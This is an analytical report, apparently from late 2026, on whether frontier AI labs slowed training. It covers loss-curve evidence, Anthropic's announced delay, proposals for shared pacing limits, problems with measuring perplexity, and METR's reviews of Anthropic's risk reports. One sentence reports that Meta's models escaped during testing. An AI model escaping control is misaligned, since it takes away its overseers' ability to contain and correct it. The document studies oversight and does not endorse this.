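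Outside measurements also suggest this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models for METR, found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain measured is also consistent with this.

These measurements can't show that the summer's pauses made no difference. Both labs mainly paused reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan explains, does not affect pretraining loss. Even a complete two-week stop in pretraining would be hard to detect. At OpenAI's recent rate, the logarithm of perplexity falls by about 0.006 in two weeks, too little to identify reliably in a curve with 13 models. Progress might also have been even faster without the pauses. The evidence rules out a large, sustained slowdown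 in pretraining at OpenAI, but not a brief delay.

On November 30, Anthropic announced the clearest new slowdown, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Six weeks can be significant when progress is this fast. At OpenAI's recent rate, it corresponds to a fall of about 0.018 in the logarithm of perplexity, more than four fifths of what OpenAI gained in a whole year before February, though Anthropic's rate may differ. Anthropic also already had its much stronger November model, so the delay applied to that model's successor.

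OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX seem to have made no comparable announcement since early September. Meta had reported similar escapes by its own models during testing, so it also had a reason to reconsider its training. A lab may slow down without saying so, as Anthropic did in the summer. But Pachocki's hope had not come true by early December. Two companies had voluntarily slowed down, and only one had announced a new slowdown since he wrote his essay.

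Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the summer's changes were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, judged the pause more favourably. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. By her test, the restart on August 28 was not a failure if the new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI says they were, but it set the requirements itself and decided that it had met them.

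### The missing agreement

By December 5, the labs had no joint or independently verified pacing scheme in operation and had only exchanged data and proposals. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss curve gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He expected further transformative abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test text reached about 0.68 to 0.70. At OpenAI's recent rate, a developer would cross that range in about seven weeks, so labs would have to agree on how to test such models before the first one arrived.

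The labs would also need a common way to measure perplexity. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,200 pieces and the other into 1,500, their averages are 0.75 and 0.60. If the limit forbade averages below 0.70, only the second model would breach it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this difference, but the labs would still have to test their models on the same text, which none of them had trained on.

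A limit on computing power would be easier to measure but might miss models that advance the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in a single training run. A pacing rule that applied only to larger runs would not have slowed those models.

Verification would require labs to reveal information that could help their rivals. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR had far more access in November for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence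 that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on the removed evidence, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to take much of the rest on trust.

Even with full access, evaluators cannot always tell whether a lab has crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If the labs agreed to pause at such a threshold, they would also need to agree on who decides doubtful cases and whether training stops in the meantime.
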